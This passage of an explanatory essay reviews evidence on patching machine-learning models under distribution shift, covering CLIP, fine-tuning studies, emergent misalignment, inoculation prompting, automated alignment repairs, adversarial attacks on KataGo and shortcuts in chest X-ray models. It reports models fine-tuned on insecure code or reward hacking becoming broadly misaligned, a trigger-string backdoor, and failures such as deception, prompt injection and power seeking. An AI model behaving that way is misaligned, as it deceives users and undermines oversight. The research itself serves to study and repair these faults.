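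These controlled experiments are much better evidence about causes than the surveys. Their main weakness is scale. The models trained with Flickr captions had under 40% accuracy on ImageNet, while the CLIP model that Radford and colleagues adapted started at about 76%, so the conclusion about full-sized CLIP is partly an extrapolation. Fang and colleagues also attribute the gains to more diverse data without varying diversity separately. The Flickr data may teach more general features, or it may simply include more pictures like those in the shifted tests.

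Results with ImageNet pretraining hint that the benefit of broader training data depends on how well the data match the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, pretraining changed the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data for models of camera-trap pictures, but it only moved models for satellite images along their existing line. Miller and colleagues suggest that networks learn from ImageNet to handle many camera angles. This would help at a new camera site but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

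### Removing a style of picture

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates of test pictures from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that this overlap had raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders could not repeat the check because OpenAI did not release the training data. A search for duplicates would also find a copy of a particular banana sketch but miss the more important source of familiarity, which is the thousands of other sketches of bananas in that style.

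*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by removing a whole style from the training data. The study used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, which shrank from 400 million to 200 million after near-duplicates were dropped. It trained a classifier to separate natural pictures, which keep fine textures, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and flat graphics, and set aside mixed cases such as collages. It then trained CLIP on natural pictures only and tested it on renditions. The study found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions came from having trained on renditions.

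This may not matter to an engineer whose users upload sketches, since a model that has seen sketches handles them better, but it matters a great deal for conditions that are rare on the web. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, worse than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues looked for similar pictures in the training data and found almost none. They called it "a naive assumption" that a large enough dataset would make everything familiar.

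Adding the missing pictures, which supporters of broad data may say is easy, works for handwritten digits, but it is a patch and requires knowing what is missing. In a lecture at MIT in autumn 2024, Sara Beery argued that even datasets of billions of pictures cannot represent the world for long, because the world keeps changing, as when snow falls or a manufacturer updates the cameras on mapping cars. She also retold a social media exchange about robot vacuum cleaners that smeared dog mess across floors. The makers reportedly collected a large and varied set of pictures of dog mess, and a customer replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his machine mistook black stripes for cliffs. Pooling more data may not help at all where the relation between input and answer differs from place to place.

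### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Later tests suggest that broad training has reduced some failures much more than others. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the paper's other tests. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and newer models, including SigLIP2, on natural pictures that are hard to classify and on typographic attacks, which place misleading text in the picture. Versions of CLIP that had been made more robust sometimes did worse on the natural pictures. This resembles Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial changes does not reliably carry over to natural ones.

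Scale alone does not explain the differences either. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that the robustness of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to corrupted pictures does not simply follow their number of parameters. Because the benchmark tests corrupted pictures, it is only indirect evidence about natural shifts.

The most direct test of spurious correlations is *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025). It collected 124 types from existing multiple-choice questions about pictures, then tested 15 vision-language models. The best model scored 37.1%, so even very broad training had left these models with many shortcuts.

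That score overstates how often shortcuts mislead the models in ordinary use, because the researchers started from cases that GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, got wrong. Taori and colleagues had shown the effect of such filtering with ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Among models more accurate than that network, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Newer models may therefore improve quickly on SpuriVerse as well, so a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

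Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the paper takes this as a sign that the models learned to avoid shortcuts they had not trained on. This is more encouraging than the UrbanCars experiment, where repairing one cue did not protect against another. The difference may be that these models were fine-tuned on many kinds of false cue instead of one. If so, a varied enough set of patches could give some of the general protection that deeper methods aim for. A stricter test would take the unseen cues from pictures that another team collected without using GPT-4o's mistakes to choose them.

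## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Fine-tuning is the usual way to patch a language model. Engineers collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model further on them. The most uncertain step in the causal confusion argument was whether this can override false cues from the original training. A fine-tuned model can pass a test while retaining most of what it learned earlier. Engineers also test only some of the situations a model will meet, so they need to know how far the effects of fine-tuning extend to the rest.

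### What fine-tuning changes inside a small model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied models small enough to analyze mechanistically. In their main experiment, they pretrained a language model on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on strings without that pattern.

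The rule the model learned depended on how common questions about b had been in pretraining. When they made up only 0.1% of the counting questions, the fine-tuned model did well only where the shortcut worked. When they were common, the model also did well on strings without the pattern, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked it too.

Models that took the shortcut still had the old skill. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which keeps each training step small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, while accuracy on b fell. A simple linear classifier could also recover the number of a's from the network's intermediate outputs. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an existing capability. Fine-tuning changed more than the wrapper in networks they had compiled from a hand-written program. It changed which letters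 these networks attended to, but only with a higher learning rate and no false cue in the data.

They also fine-tuned models that write short stories to stop using plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. At the higher of two learning rates, the most effective fine-tuning recipe cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

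All but one of the percentages in this test match a whole number out of 16, so the samples were probably very small. The training error is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

Fine-tuning that appears to remove an unwanted behavior may therefore only suppress it. Jain and colleagues warn that later training on an apparently unrelated task could accidentally bring it back. Suppression can still be useful. Last-layer retraining also leaves an image network's information about backgrounds in place and only reduces its influence on the answer. But engineers would need to repeat their tests after every round of training. The experiments cannot show how often production models, which are far larger, retain a suppressed behavior.

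### Learning to find causes from a fixed record

The causal confusion argument also held that a model trained on fixed data will be wrong about causes when it starts to act. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a model can at least learn how to discover causes.

The simplest environment has five variables, A to E, linked by cause and effect in a new pattern each time. An expert sets each variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. During training, the agent only learns to predict the expert's next action and never acts for itself.

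Lampinen and colleagues left out of the training data every pattern in which variable D influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E, and the agent had to discover this from its own experiments. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best ones more often than any of four simpler rules did, including two based on correlations alone. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed the agent which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations absent from training.

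Explanations in the training data helped with a harder problem. In another task, the agent had to pick the odd one out among several objects, and in training the right object always differed from the rest in shape, colour and texture. As with the stars and moons, several rules fitted the data equally well. Some agents also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned only shape. When each feature later singled out a different object, these agents chose by shape, while agents whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture. The explanations resolved an ambiguity that more examples of the same kind could not have resolved, but whoever wrote them had to know the intended rule.

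The last experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experiments with three features, and the third feature was never the right one. The model could still find the answer when the third feature was right, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues had searched for examples that worked well on the other two features, so the result shows that the model could do this, but not that it could do it reliably.

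These results answer part of the causal confusion argument. A model that had read many accounts of sales trials might suggest first testing the shorts giveaway on random days. This doesn't contradict the rule that correlations alone can't establish causes, because the training data recorded what happened when an expert intervened. The agents also had to intervene at test time, not just watch, which is little help when even the first mistake would be too harmful.

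Lampinen and colleagues add that their causal structures were small and contained no loops, and they expect training through action to produce more robust strategies. Because the agents learned by ordinary imitation, the results support using broader data that includes experiments and explanations more than changing the training objective.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by promoting anti-human views. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They found the same effect after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It even appeared after fine-tuning on harmless statements of unusual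 taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after fine-tuning on statements of popular taste.

Repairing a model by fine-tuning uses the same kind of training, so the effects may also spread to subjects nobody thought to test. The UrbanCars repairs had side effects too, but on another cue in the same picture, whereas insecure code and opinions about humanity have much less in common. The spread could also be useful, since a repair might fix related failures that aren't in its training examples.

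Emergent misalignment also shows that a small change inside the network can have wide effects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs even when engineers freeze the model and train a single rank-1 adapter, about the simplest change they can make to one of its weight matrices. A thin wrapper of the kind Jain and colleagues found might therefore alter far more behaviour than its size suggests.

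Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Some explain it as a shift in the model's persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to treating models like people and argues that the effect should be studied as generalisation from the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across test questions. They could use the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for other kinds of fine-tuning, engineers could estimate where a patch's effects will spread before they apply it.

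The size of the effect is harder to establish than its existence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the usual score changed substantially when researchers re-scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. That score also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the original and with a model fine-tuned on matched harmless data, which is a better way to measure the side effects of a patch.

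### Changing the instructions instead of the answers

Tan and colleagues proposed an easy way to limit such spread. The engineer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and removes it when the model is deployed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

One experiment by Wichers and colleagues closely resembles the planted-cue tests on images. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. They reversed this pattern in the test data. They trained some of the models with an added sentence saying that reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment.

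Over at least ten runs, the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false cue. Precise wordings worked better than vague ones, and sentences about food or shoe size did much worse. Adding an instruction to ignore the category only at test time, with the training prompts unchanged, made little difference.

Like the city column in the rent example, the added sentence gives the model something else to attribute the odd pattern to. But every training example contains the sentence, so the method depends on the model having learned what the sentence means before fine-tuning.

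Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Standard training raises the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the instruction raises p for a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.90, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

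Other results mostly fit this account. In the restaurant test, the wordings that made the original model follow the false cue most strongly also worked best in training, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlations in three other tests were 0.57 to 0.69. A coding experiment fits less well. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions, the model later wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, although none of the instructions had made the original model cheat. Perhaps the instructions made cheating more likely, but still too rare to show up.

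The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data for insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes, and it sharply reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. An instruction that described writing code but mentioned no fault had no such effect.

The instruction can be fairly general. In another test, the training data paired insecure code with a trigger string, and the model learned to misbehave whenever the string appeared. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly reduced the misbehavior, so the engineer didn't need to know what the trigger was.

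But the repair is incomplete. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so the instruction had limited the fault's spread without removing it. A prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring back the broad misalignment. In the restaurant test, the treated model relied more on ambiance when a prompt told it to. As with the wrappers in Jain and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that the model had kept the unwanted rule and training had changed when the rule applied.

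Wichers and colleagues note several limits. An engineer must know about the fault before fine-tuning, so the method is still a patch. In a test on false agreement with users, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. In two of the six models they tested, the method also made the model more likely to misbehave on request. They tested it only on supervised examples, not on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

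### Ten repairs by automated researchers

If engineers can name and measure a fault, AI systems can now do much of the work of finding a patch. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes away specific safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study from the AI company Anthropic.

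For each of ten failures, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and building on one another's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. The agents could not see the test questions or train the model on answers from a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

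(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Raising a score from 0.40 to 0.85, for example, closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 75%, 75% and 12% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a combined score of 41%, whereas an ordinary average would give 54%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

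| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed by the best method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96 |
| Deception | Stated falsehoods under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in its input data | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67 |
| Social bias | Let a person's group affect its answers | 60 |
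| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information | 57 |
| Power seeking | Took harmful actions for needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source did not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's false belief | 26 |

The agents reduced all ten failures, closing about 60% of the gap on average. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy results, usually more than 150.

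The tests on unfamiliar situations matter more for distribution shift. Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten. They then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and the chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The strictest test used simulated conversations that were designed to provoke the failures and had not been used to choose the methods. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

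The repairs generalised only when the agents had to improve on several different benchmarks. This fits the earlier result that fine-tuning on many kinds of false visual cue helped with cues outside the training set. High scores on several benchmarks still did not guarantee that a repair would generalise. In one variation, the agents could try only methods that another model judged to be novel. The best of these closed 34% of the sycophancy gap, up from 23% without that rule, but it was barely better than the original model in the simulated conversations.

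The winning repair for deception shows how carefully chosen examples can achieve some of what a deeper method would. Simply training the model to contradict false statements in a prompt might teach it to contradict any statement there. The AI agent therefore built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so within each pair only the truth of the statement could determine the response. This removes the false cue, as balancing birds and backgrounds does in pictures, but the agent had to anticipate the shortcut.

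The correct answers in that repair came from the target model when it answered without pressure. Across all attempts, 74% of the methods used the model's own outputs as training data. As in Waterbirds, the model often seems to have already had the knowledge it needed, and fine-tuning changed when it used that knowledge.

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran searches that addressed all ten failures together. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and had to avoid making any failure significantly worse. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the score on the simulated conversations, so this result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the main experiment is.

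Chen and colleagues caution that their benchmarks and simulated conversations only approximate real use, and that the repairs may have damaged abilities they did not measure. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important gap given Jain and colleagues' results.

The hidden benchmarks also tested new examples of failures people had already identified. An automated researcher has no score to improve when a failure is unknown or too rare to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a new system's failures from those of earlier versions. This would help only if new failures resemble old ones.

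## Repeated attack and repair in Go

Anthropic's automated researchers could repair only failures that someone had already named. In the board game Go, by contrast, researchers can train an opponent to find a program's failures, repair the program, and then train another opponent. Few settings seem better suited to patching. Go's rules never change, so whether a player can save a group of stones in a given position does not depend on who is playing. An unusual opponent therefore causes a covariate shift, and no unrecorded factor like the weather changes the right answer. Developers can also generate as many training games as their computing budget allows.

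### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations.

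Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass when ending the game meant losing. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which played about as well as before.

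When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the repaired program, they found a more serious weakness. In what they call the cyclic attack, the new adversary builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

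The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, a search that can take over an hour on a high-end home computer. But the adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have beaten several more top programs the same way.

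KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. If so, the method is much like a shortcut, because it gives the right answer in nearly all the games KataGo plays against itself.

Targeted repairs had dealt with earlier weaknesses. Tony Wang mentions a complicated opening sequence and the ladder, a long zigzag chase across the board. For ladders, KataGo's developer gave the network an extra input that marks the stones an opponent can capture in one, much like adding a city column to the table of rents. A programmer can write an exact test for a ladder or a premature pass. Rings are harder to define because they vary in size, in what they enclose and in what surrounds them, and the developer tried to repair the ring weakness with examples instead.

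### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring of stones.

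Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of this repair and tested two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, revised 2025). The table shows how much the defending program searched, how often the attacker won, and the computing used for the attack as a percentage of all the computing used to train the defender.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Cost of attack (%) |
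|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72 | 10 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
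| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained, "atari" | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained, "atari" | 4,096 | 4 | 5 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained, "stall" | 512 | 91 | 9 |
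| Different architecture | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5 | 393 |
| Different architecture | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The hand-made positions protected KataGo against the original adversary but not against new ones. In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit, as if it could then take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though the network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. In UrbanCars, repairs to one false cue created a weakness to another. Tseng and colleagues did not establish whether the KataGo repair had likewise created this weakness or whether it was already there.

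In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The next adversary won with a larger, oblong ring.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training its adversary. They started from the 2022 KataGo and trained it with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved program, and repeated the cycle nine times. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Two adversaries trained separately from the series also succeeded when the program searched fewer positions.

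All of these attacks used rings. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but what the program learned from one ring did not reliably carry over to the next. The repair also seems to have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the 2022 KataGo won 66% of games against the final program when both searched 4,096 positions per move.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This should have helped if the weakness came from local processing. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch and estimated that it played at the level of top human professionals when it searched 32,768 positions per move. The original adversary won 2.5% of games without having played against it before, and a retrained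 version won 78%. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. They suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

### The price of an attack

These percentages understate how much computing the attacks took relative to the repairs. The nine-round program's training took about 28,300 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), but about 21,700 of those went into the original KataGo. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but about 21% of what the nine rounds added. Most of that addition went into training the practice adversaries, which took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

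KataGo's official repair was much smaller. The share of its training games that started from positions based on known attacks never exceeded a few tenths of a percent. If those games took as much compute as the others, they probably used less than 100 of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days of training between December 2022 and May 2024. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a far larger set of examples might do.

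By contrast, the 467% figure for the transformer overstates the compute used to attack it specifically, because most of that compute went into training the original adversary against KataGo, before the transformer was involved. Retraining the adversary against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used for the transformer's own short training.

### Two readings of the result

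Tseng and colleagues' main conclusion is that none of the defences withstood newly trained adversaries. They also propose a standard called human robustness, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill, told when to take over, could consistently get a much better result. None of the programs met it, although novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. This is the strongest evidence here against adding examples one failure at a time. People learn a general idea about rings from an explanation, but KataGo did not learn one that held up against new variants, even from many examples.

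The repairs also made attacks harder. The 2022 KataGo lost 72% of games even when searching ten million positions per move, while the repaired programs lost between 27% and 56% when searching 65,536. Both separately trained adversaries stopped improving before they could beat the nine-round program at high search, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo at that level. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo take too much compute to exploit.

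Attacks did not get steadily harder, though. The attack on the May 2024 version did better than the one on the December 2023 version, despite the extra repairs. It also needed about 290 GPU-days beyond the adversary of May 2023, compared with about 1,100 for the earlier attack. The researchers had changed how they trained the adversary, so the improvement may reflect better attack methods rather than a weaker defence. The atari adversary passed a 60% win rate against the nine-round program at 256 positions per move sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the unrepaired KataGo.

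The first reading matters more for a developer who must stop every determined attacker. If it is enough for an attack to take more effort than it is worth, the second reading is somewhat reassuring, provided the program searches deeply enough.

### Adversarial training for images

Training on an attacker's successes is called adversarial training, and engineers use it on image classifiers too. They usually replace the average error with

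average over the training pictures of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), for all δ no larger than ε,

where δ is a change to the pixels and ε is the largest change allowed. At each step, the engineer looks for the small change that most increases the error, then trains the network to classify the altered picture correctly.

This goes further than adding a few positions to KataGo's training because it changes the objective, but the engineer still chooses in advance which family of input changes to defend against. Wang and colleagues describe it as a somewhat effective defence that takes a lot of computation. Taori and colleagues surveyed ImageNet models and found that protection against tiny pixel changes doesn't necessarily extend to other kinds of change.

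### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed since these attacks. In May 2024, its developers announced a larger series of networks, which they expected to be the strongest yet. Tseng and colleagues attacked a network from the smaller series. More recently, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a game-analysis service, reported that KataGo had released transformer-based networks that made fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Better play in ordinary fights is weak evidence that a network can resist an adversary, and the earlier transformer was vulnerable. Only new attacks on these networks could show whether the ring weakness remains.

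In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied the program for months, and in the deciding game he focused on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, 2026).

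The best human player needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary play, while a much weaker player gave KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won with the ring attack. They played different versions of KataGo, so the comparison is only approximate. It still shows that a program's strength in ordinary play is a poor predictor of its worst-case performance.

### What an adversary adds

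A repair can help a lot under ordinary shifts and still fail against an adversary, because an adversary seeks out the positions where the program does worst. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous ring, all equally common in ordinary games, and a repair fixes 90 of them. Losses to rings in ordinary games fall by 90%. But an adversary that finds one of the other ten can use it in every game, so its win rate may hardly change, though finding one may take longer.

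The Go experiments are good evidence that patches leave gaps, but they don't show how often an ordinary change in conditions would expose one. Players had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before their attacks. The worst case matters much more where people profit from a failure, as in fraud or spam, because they will look for the gap and share it once they find it. A system that optimises against another model's score can also find gaps without any hostile person, as in reward hacking.

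The experiments do not compare patches with causal methods, because none of the three defences was causal. Two added training games and the third changed the architecture. KataGo also does not fit the causal confusion argument well. It learned by acting, and its search applies the exact rules of Go, so it already has a perfect model of what each move does to the board. It still loses because its search cannot follow every line of play to the end and has to rely on the network's evaluation of the positions where it stops. An accurate model of the mechanism is therefore not enough when working out the consequences takes too much computation.

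Tseng and colleagues suggest changing whom the program trains against, which is the closest they come to proposing a deeper method. Some training methods maintain a population of different strategies, and others aim directly for play that no opponent can exploit. One of the latter has scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Programs trained in these ways might discover ring attacks and learn to counter them before anyone identifies them, but Tseng and colleagues did not try these methods on Go.

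## Failures and repairs in hospitals and driverless cars

Hospitals and driverless cars are a better guide than the Go attacks to how repairs hold up under ordinary changes, because patients and school bus drivers are not trying to defeat a model. The evidence is uneven because most studies of medical models reuse stored X-rays and do not track how a repair performs in daily care, whereas American regulators publish dated reports of what went wrong with driverless cars and what the company changed.

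### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

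| Training pictures | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scores far higher than the other two when tested on both together, but much of its AUC of 0.931 comes from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose we pair a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without it. A model that ranks X-rays only by hospital orders the pair correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH, which happens 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same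 hospital, and the model is right half the time. Its AUC should therefore be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model.

A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the pictures from these two institutions. This doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows which hospital her pictures come from. Within each hospital, the pooled model scored about the same as a model trained only on that hospital's pictures.

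To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new pictures from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score on those two hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

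Balancing disease rates across hospitals is therefore a workable patch for this cue, and it is the label balancing that Wang and Veitch recommend before applying IRM. But someone first has to suspect that the networks are using the hospital as a cue. The networks could also recognise the department within Mount Sinai, and disease rates can differ between departments.

The study does not show that pooling did harm. In Indiana, the pooled model scored highest of the three models, although only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so its lead is uncertain. The three institutions also labeled their images differently. Indiana had people read the radiology reports, NIH used a program with handwritten rules, and Mount Sinai used a program trained on a few hundred reports. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may be due to disagreement about what counts as pneumonia, which a new training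 objective would not fix.

The same kind of failure appeared in models for detecting COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed when tested in new hospitals. They blame the way researchers had gathered the training images. If most of the COVID-19 images come from one source and most of the others from another, any mark that identifies the source also predicts the diagnosis. They add that even a good score at an outside hospital does not prove that a model relies on signs of disease, because the outside images may contain the same shortcut.

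### Moving a correction to another hospital

Networks can also infer a patient's age, race and sex from a chest X-ray, and may use them as shortcuts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether corrections for this still work in new settings. They studied X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. The corrections narrowed performance gaps between patient groups on data like the training data, but the models that did best there often lost their advantage in new settings. As with the tumour-detection benchmark, results at familiar hospitals were a poor basis for choosing a model to use elsewhere.

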